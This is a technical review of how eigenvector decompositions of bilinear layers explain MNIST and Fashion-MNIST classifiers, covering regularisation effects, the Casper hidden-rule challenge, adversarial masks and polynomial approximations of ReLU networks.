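The simplest interaction is a single product, $x_1x_2$. When both inputs are 0 or 1, it is the logical AND, since it equals 1 only if both are 1. One bilinear neuron computes it, with $W=(1,0)$ and $V=(0,1)$. The matrix before and after symmetrisation is

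$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The symmetric matrix sends $(1,1)$ to half of itself and $(1,-1)$ to minus half of itself. Its eigenvalues are therefore $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and its eigenvectors, scaled to length one, are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The product becomes

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

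| Input | Sum component | Difference component | $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

(Negative inputs can occur because the embedding mixes pixels with positive and negative weights.)

Neither component computes AND on its own. The sum component responds when either input is active, and more strongly when both are. The difference component subtracts something whenever the inputs differ. The sum component alone gives the right answer for $(1,1)$, but 1/4 instead of 0 for $(1,0)$, and 0 instead of −1 for $(1,-1)$. The eigenvalues are equal in magnitude, so their size is no reason to keep one component over the other.

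*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* notes that a symmetrised neuron has rank at most two and splits into a signed sum of two squares. If the neuron's patterns $W_a$ and $V_a$ have length one and dot product $c$, the eigenvalues are $(c+1)/2$ and $(c-1)/2$. The neuron is a single square only when the patterns are identical or exact opposites, so nearly every neuron has one positive and one negative component.

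Pearce and colleagues found a trained version of this AND rule in a language model. One output feature, a direction they had obtained from a sparse autoencoder, is active on negations such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. It needs both a negation and a sentiment signal that would otherwise favour negative words such as "bad". The feature's two outlying eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. The sentiment signal alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation strongly activates the positive one. Listing only the positive eigenvector would therefore have hidden the AND. Together, the two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66.

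### Signs, biases and pixels

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary because $(-v\cdot x)^2=(v\cdot x)^2$. If a picture of the eigenvector shows positive weights in blue and negative weights in red, swapping the colours doesn't change the logit. An image produces a large response if it matches either the blue regions or the red regions, but if it matches both, the overlaps cancel. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, the logical "one or the other but not both". In the workshop paper, they chose each sign so that the blue part resembled the images with the strongest responses. This makes the pictures easier to read, but it can draw attention away from the red part, which matters just as much.

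The classifier sets the sign of each eigenvalue, which determines whether an input that matches the eigenvector raises or lowers the logit. Neuroscientists had already interpreted quadratic models of brain cells this way. *Cross-orientation suppression in visual area V2* (2017) treats eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues as features that excite a cell and those with negative eigenvalues as features that suppress it. The cells it studied had an average of 7.6 excitatory features and 5.8 suppressive ones.

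A layer without biases can only compute squares and products. It therefore gives the same logits for $x$ and $-x$, and doubling the brightness of an image multiplies every logit by four. With biases $b$ and $c$, the layer becomes

$$(Wx+b)\odot(Vx+c)=Wx\odot Vx+(c\odot Wx+b\odot Vx)+b\odot c$$

This adds a linear part and a constant. The eigenvector method still works if one appends a constant 1 to the input and the biases to the weight matrices as an extra column. A linear effect then becomes an interaction with the constant. For example, the function $x_1$ is the product of $x_1$ and 1, so it has the same matrix as the AND rule and splits in the same way:

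$$x_1=\tfrac14(x_1+1)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-1)^2$$

Even the effect of a single input requires two opposed components. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models after finding that this did not reduce accuracy.

To display an eigenvector as an image, one has to undo the embedding. If $p$ is the list of pixels and $x=Ep$, then

$$v\cdot x=v\cdot(Ep)=(E^\top v)\cdot p$$

so $E^\top v$ is an image whose overlap with the pixels equals the eigenvector's overlap with $x$. This step is exact too, but the images need not be perpendicular or equally long, and they depend on how the embedding scales its outputs. Suppose a classifier computes $p_1p_2$, but its embedding doubles the first pixel, $x_1=2p_1$ and $x_2=p_2$, and the layer makes up for this by computing $\tfrac12x_1x_2$. The eigenvectors still lie along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, but as images they are now $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$. A different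 embedding has changed the pictures, although the classifier computes the same function of the pixels.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* avoids this problem by rewriting the embedding so that its rows are perpendicular unit vectors and moving the leftover factor into the next layer. The eigenvectors then match those of the full 784 by 784 matrix of pixel pairs, which depends only on the function from pixels to logits.

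### The neurons are already a CP decomposition

The eigenvectors are not the only exact way to split the classifier. With the output weights included, the layer's tensor is

$$T_{kij}=\sum_a P_{ka}W_{ai}V_{aj}$$

This is a CP decomposition with one outer product per neuron. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) calls CP the natural choice when the factors should be meaningful, because it is the only one of the five formats compared that has a uniqueness guarantee. Applying CP to a bilinear layer may just recover the layer's neurons.

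In the model with 300 inputs, 300 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, all 300 patterns in $W$ are linearly independent for typical weights, as are all 300 in $V$ and any ten columns of $P$. These counts sum to $300+300+10=610$, which is above the minimum of $2\times300+2=602$ in Kruskal's condition. The tensor therefore has no other CP decomposition with 300 terms or fewer.

Trained weights may not be typical, but the condition still holds if the rows of $W$ are independent, the rows of $V$ are independent, and no two neurons have proportional output weights, since the total is then at least the required 602. With 300 inputs and 305 neurons, the condition fails because the requirement rises to 612 while the total stays at 610. Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the neurons might still be unique.

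However, this uniqueness applies to $T$, and the logits determine only the symmetrised version of $T$. Symmetrising replaces each neuron's outer product with two, one of which has the input patterns swapped. There are now 600 terms, so the condition requires a total of 1,202. Each output pattern appears twice, so the output patterns contribute 1 to the total instead of 10, and the total is at most 601. The condition no longer holds, and the decomposition is not unique, because the two terms from one neuron add up to a rank-two matrix times an output pattern, and a rank-two matrix can be split into two rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways.

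The neurons could still be unique as whole units, with both terms kept together, but that is a different mathematical problem. Borsoi and colleagues list partially symmetric decompositions and decompositions into blocks of higher rank as generalisations of CP to be studied in their own right.

The AND rule shows that different sets of neurons can give the same symmetrised matrix, and therefore the same eigenvectors. One neuron can compute $x_1x_2$ by multiplying the two inputs. Two neurons can compute the same function by squaring $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/2$, with output weights 1 and −1.

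### What justifies choosing eigenvectors

One reason to prefer eigenvectors to neurons, as the last example showed, is that they depend only on the function that gives the logit, provided the input coordinates are fixed and no two eigenvalues are equal. Exactness does not favour eigenvectors, because the neurons' contributions also add up exactly to the logits. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* offers some evidence that the units of trained bilinear networks are less reliable than what they compute together. Across autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparsity, individual units agreed by 15 to 50%, while the spaces the units spanned agreed by more than 90% for similar sparsity levels.

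Eigenvectors can also be ranked by the size of their eigenvalues, and each term contains one pattern, rather than the two in each neuron. But each digit needs its own set of eigenvectors, while all ten digits share the same neurons. The 300-neuron classifier has 183,000 weights after the embedding, whereas ten symmetric matrices contain 451,500 independent numbers, about two and a half times as many. The full eigendecomposition therefore takes more numbers to describe than the original weights, and becomes shorter only if most eigenvectors can be dropped.

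Sharkey had warned that any choice of basis would be "somewhat arbitrary", because a linear map does not determine one. Sharkey suggested looking at the largest entries of the tensor, applying a higher-order SVD, or using the data to find patterns that occur independently. Unlike eigenvectors, the last option takes into account how strongly real images overlap with each pattern.

Pearce and colleagues chose a separate eigendecomposition for each digit because the meaning of each output is already known. When no meaningful outputs are available, they suggest the higher-order SVD, which flattens the tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. The SVD of this matrix finds combinations of digits that share an interaction matrix, and one can then split each interaction matrix into eigenvectors.

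Treating each digit separately can also mislead because, as in a linear classifier, only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding the same symmetric matrix to all ten $Q_k$ could change every eigenvector without changing any probability. A pattern that appears for the digit 3 might therefore raise all ten logits equally, without making a 3 more probable.

The researchers encountered this problem in a language model, where the eigenvectors for the word "swim" at first reflected grammatical patterns that apply to any verb. They subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs, which helped remove these patterns. In a two-class task, they decomposed the difference between the two logits. But they computed the digit eigenvectors from each logit separately. Subtracting the average of the ten interaction matrices from each matrix would remove the ambiguity.

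### Overlapping and mixed patterns

Pearce and colleagues doubted from the start that eigenvectors would always be meaningful units. Because the eigenvectors for one digit must be perpendicular, the method might split one feature across several eigenvectors, or produce eigenvectors that make sense only in combination.

Suppose a digit's logit is $(a\cdot x)^2+(b\cdot x)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors representing two pen strokes that share some pixels and have dot product 0.6. The eigenvectors lie along $a+b$, with eigenvalue 1.6, and $a-b$, with eigenvalue 0.4, so neither shows a single stroke. For an image of either stroke, the logit is 1.36, and the first eigenvector contributes 1.28 of it. Keeping only that eigenvector preserves most of the logit for these images but doesn't show that the classifier used two separate strokes.

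*Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages* (2025) makes the same objection to eigenvectors in models of brain cells. It argues that the real features are probably not perpendicular, so the eigenvectors mix them. It instead describes its quadratic filters as combinations of curved edge detectors.

The objection is sound, but no method could recover the strokes from this matrix alone. Replacing $a$ and $b$ with $0.8a+0.6b$ and $-0.6a+0.8b$ gives the same sum of squares for every image, so the digit's logit can't show which pair is right. Any method that picks a pair has to add an assumption. The curved edge detectors are one such assumption. *A Low-Rank Method for Characterizing High-Level Neural Computations* (2017) uses another, recombining the components it finds into the inputs of logical AND or OR units. That could undo the split of an AND rule, but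 the fit can get stuck in poor solutions, so the procedure restarts until 50 attempts in a row bring no improvement.

Other digits can also supply the missing information. If a second digit's logit is $(a\cdot x)^2+2(b\cdot x)^2$, a CP decomposition of both matrices together recovers $a$ and $b$ exactly, because the two digits weight the strokes in different proportions. Separate eigendecompositions don't use this difference. Finding patterns shared across all ten digits is harder in a full classifier, where 300 neurons can produce up to 600 squares, too many for Kruskal's condition to apply. Pearce and colleagues expect the orthogonality constraint to do the most harm when many eigenvalues are large, and suggest sparse dictionary learning on the tensor to relax it.

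Eigenvectors would still mix meanings even if they did not have to be orthogonal. Let $a$ and $b$ now be patterns in opposite corners of the image that never occur together. The single term $(a\cdot x+b\cdot x)^2$ then equals $(a\cdot x)^2$ on images with the first pattern and $(b\cdot x)^2$ on images with the second. It differs from the sum of those two squares only by the cross term $2(a\cdot x)(b\cdot x)$, which is zero on all the training images, so training does not penalise the classifier for combining the patterns.

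Pearce and colleagues predicted that if digits were small enough to fit in one quadrant of the image, a single eigenvector would probably contain patterns for all four quadrants. In their language model, the top positive eigenvector for "swim" also combined patterns. It responded to "love to", which a verb can follow, and to text about putting on clothes, where "swim" would be the start of "swimsuit".

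## What the eigenvectors of MNIST classifiers show

Pearce and colleagues tried the eigenvector method on digit classifiers in two papers. Pearce and colleagues presented the first at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, and the longer second paper appeared at another conference, ICLR, in 2025. The classifiers have the design described in the previous section, but the standard settings differ:

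| | Workshop paper | ICLR paper |
|---|---|---|
| Width of embedding and hidden layer | 300 | 512 |
| Bilinear layers | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Noise during training | at every layer, 0.33 of the input's standard deviation | on the pixels only, size 0.5 |
| Weight decay | 0.5 (1.0 for Fashion-MNIST) | 1.0 |
| Images per training step | 100 | 2,048 |

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. Both papers used the AdamW training algorithm for 20 to 100 passes through the data. With one bilinear layer, the workshop classifier has about 418,000 weights and the ICLR classifier has about 931,000.

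### Strokes, whole digits and edges

In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues showed one positive eigenvector for each of several digits. Those for 0, 2, 3 and 6 resemble the whole digit, while those for 4 and 5 emphasise parts of it. They picked the eigenvector with the largest average contribution to the logit, which favours eigenvectors that resemble whole digits because they overlap with more of the ink in an image. In the ICLR paper they ranked eigenvectors by eigenvalue instead, and more of the top ones show a single curved segment.

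The ICLR paper describes the eigenvectors in the most detail. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. Pearce and colleagues compare the first two to Gabor filters, striped patterns that fade out at the edges. This similarity may explain why two eigenvectors respond to the same stroke. If two striped patterns are a quarter of a cycle apart, their overlaps with a stroke vary like a sine and a cosine as the stroke moves up or down. The sum of their squares then stays constant, so if the eigenvalues are roughly equal, the pair detects the stroke anywhere within a small range.

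The first positive eigenvector for the 2 matches the bottom of the digit, and the second for the 6 matches the whole digit. Negative eigenvectors tend to pick out something that would turn the digit into another one. The first negative eigenvector for the 4 marks a region where ink would make it a 9. For the 5, one negative eigenvector responds to an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. The researchers find the negative eigenvectors for the 5 less intuitive than the positive ones, but negative eigenvectors have the largest eigenvalues for all four digits whose values they print:

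| Digit | Largest positive eigenvalue | Largest negative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.15 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −0.18 |
| 6 | 0.15 | −0.17 |

Both papers introduce the results with a gallery of top positive eigenvectors, which therefore leaves out the strongest pattern for each of these digits.

A picture of an eigenvector can leave much of the classifier's behaviour unexplained. In the workshop paper, the three images with the strongest response to the first positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expect the first negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel this response. That is plausible, but they didn't check it by adding up the two terms for those three images. The second positive eigenvector has 1s of one slant in its blue part and 1s of another slant in its red part, so a single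 eigenvector represents two shapes.

On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors detect edges at particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs or the neck and sleeves of a pullover. Because the overlap is squared, a pattern can respond equally to an edge from light to dark and one from dark to light. For example, a pattern with weight $1/\sqrt2$ on one pixel and $-1/\sqrt2$ on its neighbour has zero overlap with a uniform area, where both pixels have the same brightness. If one pixel has brightness 1 and the other 0, the squared overlap is 1/2, whichever pixel is brighter.

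Pearce and colleagues do not report the accuracy of their clothing classifiers. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) trained two-layer bilinear classifiers for comparison, which reached 84.6% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 97.8% on MNIST.

These descriptions illustrate what the method produces, but nothing in the galleries could have shown that one of them was wrong.

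### How many eigenvectors the classifier needs

In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues kept only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in magnitude and measured accuracy again. The drop in accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more eigenvectors, and with ten per digit it was less than 1%. That leaves a reader with 100 pictures to look at instead of 3,000. But a drop of one percentage point would still matter for a classifier that is 98% accurate, because its error rate would rise from 2% to 3%.

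The ICLR paper repeats the test at six widths from 30 to 1,000, with five training runs per width. The first few eigenvectors had a similar effect on accuracy at every width.

Pearce and colleagues also write there that keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowers accuracy by just 0.01%, which would be a single image out of MNIST's 10,000 test images. Readers can't confirm this from the plots, because the plot of classification error starts at 1% and the lowest value marked on the plot of lost accuracy is 0.1%, ten times the stated loss. Perhaps they meant 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1% and would agree with the workshop paper. The earlier figure, a loss of less than 1% with ten eigenvectors per digit, is safer.

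Truncating the classifier to a few eigenvectors preserves most of its accuracy. This doesn't show that anyone can understand those eigenvectors, because ten patterns that nobody can interpret could preserve accuracy equally well.

### Agreement between training runs

The similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs, mentioned earlier, comes from the ICLR paper and applies to the top eigenvector for each digit. Pearce and colleagues compared eigenvectors of the same rank and found that wider classifiers generally agreed more. This comparison is strict because two eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can easily swap ranks.

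The workshop paper had used a more lenient comparison, which matched each positive eigenvector of a width-300 classifier to the most similar eigenvector in another classifier. When the other classifier also had width 300, the best matches for the top five or so eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The best matches for the top eigenvectors reached only 0.5 to 0.6 when the other classifier had width 30.

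Pearce and colleagues point out that patterns with such moderate similarity can still look alike, and show an example for the digit 3. Two random patterns of 784 pixels would rarely have a similarity above 0.1, so 0.5 is far from chance. But eigenvectors that look alike can still respond quite differently to the same image. If two eigenvectors have the same length and eigenvalue and a similarity of 0.55, an image identical to the first produces a response in the second that is only $0.55^2$, or 30%, as large as in the first. At a similarity of 0.9, it is 81% as large.

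Random patterns are also a weak baseline, because eigenvectors for different digits already overlap. Comparing the eigenvectors for 3 and 8, for example, would show how much of the similarity is specific to the digit, but neither paper includes that comparison.

In an outside check, Abohwo and Mosen replaced the bilinear layer with one that applies a function to one of the two linear maps before multiplying. The function levels off for large values, so the layer no longer computes a quadratic form and its eigenvectors' contributions no longer add up exactly to the logits. They still calculated eigenvectors from the weights and compared them with those of bilinear classifiers. Averaged over five runs, the similarity was about 0.95 for the most important eigenvectors and never below 0.5.

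A second group found very similar patterns, which is reassuring. But the two kinds of classifier compute different functions, so the agreement also strengthens the earlier concern that stable patterns may reflect the data more than the classifier.

### Noise, weight decay and readable pictures

The eigenvectors are much less readable without regularisation, meaning measures such as noise and weight decay that discourage a classifier from fitting quirks of its training images. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found that the eigenvectors of an unregularised classifier looked noisy and had large values near the border, where ink is rare. Adding noise at every layer ("latent noise") removed these border values and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. That gain is 29 images in 10,000, about as large as the sampling uncertainty in either figure. Weight decay made the eigenvectors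 smoother but lowered accuracy, and using both measures gave the same accuracy as using neither.

Two bilinear classifiers can therefore be equally accurate while only one has readable eigenvectors. The decomposition is exact for both, so readability depends on training as well as architecture.

The ICLR paper varied the pixel noise from 0 to 1, on a scale where an average digit measures about 0.3. Accuracy at the five noise levels, in increasing order, was 97.6%, 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2%. More noise made the eigenvectors look more like digits, so the least accurate of the five classifiers had the most digit-like eigenvectors. Moderate noise improved both the eigenvectors' appearance and the accuracy.

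Other methods helped less. Turning random pixels black or white gave worse accuracy and less readable eigenvectors than Gaussian noise, and spatially smooth noise did not remove the border patterns at all. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had little effect even at rates above 50%. Adding noise to the activations inside the classifier also had little effect, which suggests that the pixel noise was responsible for most of the effect in the earlier paper.

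Shifting, rotating or blurring the training images made the patterns smoother or broader, but the classifiers still overfitted near the border. With shifts of up to 7 pixels, several eigenvectors had similar patterns at different positions. This fits the explanation that the 5 has two top-stroke eigenvectors because a classifier made of fixed templates needs more templates when a stroke can be in more places.

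The ICLR paper contradicts itself about how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. In the main text, Pearce and colleagues write that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum, meaning fewer large eigenvalues, and refer to an appendix for support. But in that appendix they write that noise makes the eigenvectors sparser and increases the number of important ones, while weight decay reduces that number.

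Two plots in the appendix show the effective number of nonzero entries, defined earlier. One ranges from about 280 to 400 and the other from 0 to 180. According to the plot titles, the higher range is for the pixels of the top eigenvectors and the lower range is for the eigenvalues, but the caption reverses them. The titles are more likely to be right. If the caption were correct, each digit would have 280 to 400 important eigenvalues out of 512. A symmetric matrix of random numbers would have about 370, so the trained matrices would hardly be low-rank. The titles also agree with the written analysis in two appendices. Noise therefore probably raises the rank, and the statement in the main text is a mistake.

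In the same plots, the top eigenvectors are sparse only relative to a random pattern. Their effective pixel counts are 280 to 400, so they are still spread over hundreds of pixels. A pattern of 784 random values from a normal distribution would have an effective pixel count of about 500.

### Recovering a hidden labelling rule

For a stricter test, Pearce and colleagues used a public challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. Casper trained a small convolutional network to sort MNIST images into two classes by a secret rule. Contestants had to work out the rule from the network, the images and one hint, a picture of a handwritten 1.

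According to Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, the rule measures an image's distance from the hint picture as the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels. Images at a small or large distance belong to one class, and those at a medium distance to the other. Pearce and colleagues describe the rule slightly differently, as a high cosine similarity to either the target picture or its photographic negative.

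A little algebra shows why this rule suits a bilinear layer. If every pixel $t_j$ of the target is either 0 or 1, the distance from an image $x$ is

$$\sum_j|x_j-t_j|=\sum_j t_j-2s,\qquad s=\sum_j x_j\left(t_j-\tfrac12\right)$$

The distance depends on the image only through the score $s$, its overlap with the target minus a uniform grey. "Small or large distance" then means that $s$ lies outside some band. If the band has midpoint $m$ and half-width $w$, the condition is

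$$(s-m)^2>w^2$$

This is one squared pattern compared with a threshold. (The real target has some grey pixels, so the match is approximate. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the image, so the two versions of the rule can disagree on some images.)

Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier on the task and decomposed the difference between its two logits. Only one eigenvalue was large, at 0.19, and its eigenvector matches the target. The others were at most about 0.04 in magnitude. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit quirks of the training images, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation.

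Unlike the ordinary digit classifiers, this one needed biases to work well, because a layer without biases can only compute squares centred on zero, and the band here is far from zero. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, estimated that the band runs from −17,305 to −7,762 in units of pixel brightness, with a midpoint near −12,500. These values are negative because most of the ink in a typical image falls outside the target's narrow stroke, where $t_j-\tfrac12$ is negative.

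This is the best evidence in either paper that an eigenvector can reveal what a classifier computes, because the right answer existed before the researchers looked at the weights. The method also needed neither the images nor the hint. Casper regretted giving the hint because one person had used it to find the rule by trying inputs instead of studying the inside of the network.

Pearce and colleagues did not solve Casper's original challenge. Their method doesn't apply to Casper's network, so they trained a new one with a bilinear layer. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had already published the solution. Casper designed the challenge to stop researchers from choosing a task to suit their method, and training a new network on a known rule removes much of that protection.

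The bilinear eigenvector recovers the rule behind the labels, but not the mechanism the original network used. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn studied that network's layer of 200 neurons just before the output and found 48 that respond to the target, 31 that respond to its negative, and 121 that do nothing useful. The network therefore has a separate group of neurons for each end of the band, while the bilinear model covers both ends with a single squared term. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their account by replacing each neuron's activation with its activation on another image that, by their account, should have the same effect. The network kept 93 to 94% of its answers.

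### Masks built from the weights

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to design adversarial masks, patterns that make the classifier answer wrongly when added to an image. For each eigenvector in a set of top positive eigenvectors, they calculated a mask whose overlap is 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the others in the set. These masks are the rows of a matrix called the pseudoinverse. Adding an eigenvector itself is cruder, because it overlaps with eigenvectors for other digits and could raise their logits too.

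For example, take the patterns $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0.6,0.8)$. The mask for $v_1$ is $(1,-0.75)$. Its overlap with $v_1$ is 1, and its overlap with $v_2$ is $0.6-0.6=0$, because the negative second entry cancels the contribution from the first. For the same reason, a mask calculated from an eigenvector that looks like a 3 need not look like a 3.

Adding $\varepsilon$ times the mask to an image $x$ changes the first squared overlap from $(v_1\cdot x)^2$ to $(v_1\cdot x+\varepsilon)^2$ and leaves the second unchanged. If $v_1\cdot x$ is negative, a small positive $\varepsilon$ can reduce the response, but a large enough one always increases it. The mask can also activate eigenvectors outside the set, including ones with negative eigenvalues, which lower the logit for the 3. The calculation therefore doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, so the result does test whether the mask works.

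Pearce and colleagues found that masks from the top three eigenvectors for the digit 3, on average, lowered accuracy and increased the number of images classified as a 3. Both effects were larger than those of the same masks with their pixels shuffled, which is good evidence that the eigenvectors causally affect the classifier's predictions. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because they trained this classifier with random noise on its inputs, which should make it especially tolerant of noise-like patterns such as shuffled masks. A smooth pattern unrelated to the eigenvectors would have been a stricter control.

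In a second experiment, the researchers used a classifier trained without noise, whose eigenvectors had suspicious large values near the border. They restricted the mask to outer pixels that contain ink in fewer than 1% of images, and it again lowered accuracy by more than a random mask did. The researchers had predicted this weakness from the eigenvectors, which is more useful to someone checking a classifier than recognising a stroke.

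### Explaining individual answers

In *Weight-based interpretability*, a short summary of the ICLR paper, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues say that one use of the method is to explain right and wrong answers. The ICLR paper gives two examples.

The classifier correctly labels one badly drawn 5 mainly because the evidence against 5 is weaker than the evidence against 6 or 8. The strongest positive terms are about equally large for all three digits, but the strongest negative term is only −0.72 for 5, compared with −2.09 and −2.51 for the other two.

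The other example is a 2 that looks somewhat like a 7, and the classifier mislabels it as a 7. Its top stroke is nearly horizontal and its slanted stroke is steep, which strongly activates the top eigenvector for the 7, with a contribution of 4.67. The eigenvectors for the 2 respond to a curved top and a bottom line, which are both only partly present, and the strongest of these eigenvectors contributes 1.81. Negative eigenvectors have little effect in this case.

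Both explanations follow from exact contributions to the logits, so they are more than guesses based on appearance. But they cover only two chosen images, and the classifier makes about 200 errors on the test set. Pearce and colleagues didn't redraw the 2 with a more curved top to see whether the answer changed. The examples show how someone might use eigenvectors, but not how often the explanations would be this simple.

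### Patterns shared by several digits

The higher-order SVD finds combinations of digits that share an interaction matrix. Pearce and colleagues applied it to the MNIST classifier from the ICLR paper. The most important combination, with a singular value of 0.63, separates digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly the 5. The second, with a singular value of 0.56, separates digits by the direction of the top stroke.

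These descriptions are appealing because the method wasn't designed to find horizontal or vertical lines. However, a single digit such as the 5 or the 6 sometimes dominates a combination, and the less important combinations are hard to describe. The researchers conclude that the result is no easier to interpret than separate eigenvectors for each digit. They expect the method to be more useful when a classifier has many more classes, though it would also require more computation.

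### Two bilinear layers

With a second bilinear layer, the logit is a sum of squares of sums of squares. Let $h$ be the output of the first layer. One first decomposes the second layer into eigenvectors $u_i$ with eigenvalues $\mu_i$. Each $u_i$ is a direction in the first layer's output, so it has its own interaction matrix there, with eigenvectors $v_{ij}$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_{ij}$:

$$z=\sum_i\mu_i\,(u_i\cdot h)^2,\qquad u_i\cdot h=\sum_j\lambda_{ij}\,(v_{ij}\cdot x)^2$$

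The result is a tree that starts at a digit's logit and branches once per layer. The decomposition is still exact, but the first-layer eigenvectors no longer contribute separately, because the outer square multiplies together the terms in each branch.

In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues decomposed an MNIST classifier of this kind. For each digit, the second layer typically had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative eigenvalue, so they examined only those two branches. For the digit 6, they found these patterns among the first-layer eigenvectors:

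| Branch | First-layer eigenvalue positive | First-layer eigenvalue negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | sharp lines of a 6 | vague shapes unlike a 6 |
| Negative | sharp lines unlike a 6 | vague shapes of a 6 |

They suggest that this arrangement helps reject near misses. A digit that vaguely resembles a 6 activates the vague 6 shapes in the negative branch, which lowers the logit. A real 6 does this too, but it also activates the sharp lines in the positive branch, which more than offset the reduction. They saw a similar pattern for the 9 and other digits.

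The squares allow a more precise version of this hypothesis. Let $a$ and $b$ be the total responses to the sharp 6 lines and the vague non-6 shapes, and let $c$ and $d$ be those to the sharp non-6 lines and the vague 6 shapes. If the two second-layer eigenvalues are equal in size, the branches together contribute a multiple of

$$(a-b)^2-(c-d)^2=\big[(a+c)-(b+d)\big]\,\big[(a+d)-(b+c)\big]$$

The first bracket compares sharp patterns with vague ones, and the second compares 6-like patterns with the rest. Their product is a larger form of the AND rule from the previous section, so the logit rises when an image is both sharp and 6-like. It falls for a vague 6, as the researchers expected. But it also rises when both brackets are negative, so an image with only vague shapes unlike a 6 would count as evidence for a 6. Feeding the classifier such images would test this reading. Pearce and colleagues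 present their own version of it as a hypothesis and report no test.

The two branches are also a tiny part of the tree. The model has a width of 300, so each digit has 300 second-layer eigenvectors, and each of those has 300 first-layer eigenvectors, or 90,000 per digit. Because this number grows exponentially with the number of layers, Pearce and colleagues expect the full tree to be useful for studying small models, but not to scale to large ones without improvements.

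## Approximating ReLU classifiers by polynomials

Most trained classifiers are not bilinear, so the eigenvector method does not apply to them directly. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, get around this by finding the quadratic function closest to a trained ReLU network and splitting that function into eigenvectors instead. (Rigg also worked on both bilinear papers.) Their method covers networks with one hidden layer:

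$$f(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

Belrose and Rigg define "closest" by least squares, as the function $g$ of the chosen degree that minimises the average of $\|f(x)-g(x)\|^2$. This average depends on the distribution of inputs, and with real MNIST images the result would reflect quirks of the dataset. They instead assume Gaussian inputs with a given mean and covariance, because that distribution adds the least structure beyond those two quantities. It also makes the averages easy to calculate.

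### The linear part

For a linear approximation $g(x)=Bx+a$, least squares gives

$$B=\mathrm{Cov}[f(x),x]\;\mathrm{Cov}[x]^{-1},\qquad a=\mathbb{E}[f(x)]-B\,\mathbb{E}[x]$$

If the inputs are Gaussian, the weighted sum $y$ that enters a hidden neuron is Gaussian too, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Stein's lemma then gives the covariance between the neuron's output and a pixel:

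$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mathrm{ReLU}(y),x_j)=\mathrm{Cov}(y,x_j)\;\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}'(y)]$$

The slope of ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, so its average is the probability $p$ that the neuron is active. This probability is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. After substitution the covariance matrices cancel, which leaves

$$B=W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(p)\,W_1$$

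The best linear approximation therefore multiplies the two weight matrices together after scaling each neuron by how often it is active. The constant $a$ also needs each neuron's average output, which comes from an integral over the positive half of the ReLU:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(y)]=\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the bell curve, the density of the standard normal distribution.

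### The quadratic part

A quadratic function of $x$ is a linear function of a longer list, which contains the inputs and all products of two inputs. Least squares works as before, but it now needs averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(y)\,x_jx_l]$. Belrose and Rigg write each input as $x_j=\alpha_j+\beta_jy+\varepsilon_j$, where the remainder $\varepsilon_j$ is independent of $y$. Multiplying out gives

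$$\beta_j\beta_l\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(y)y^2]+(\alpha_j\beta_l+\alpha_l\beta_j)\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(y)y]+\big(\alpha_j\alpha_l+\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_j,\varepsilon_l)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(y)]$$

Every average that remains involves a single variable and has a known formula. (The paper prints a product in the last bracket, but its own derivation leads to a sum.)

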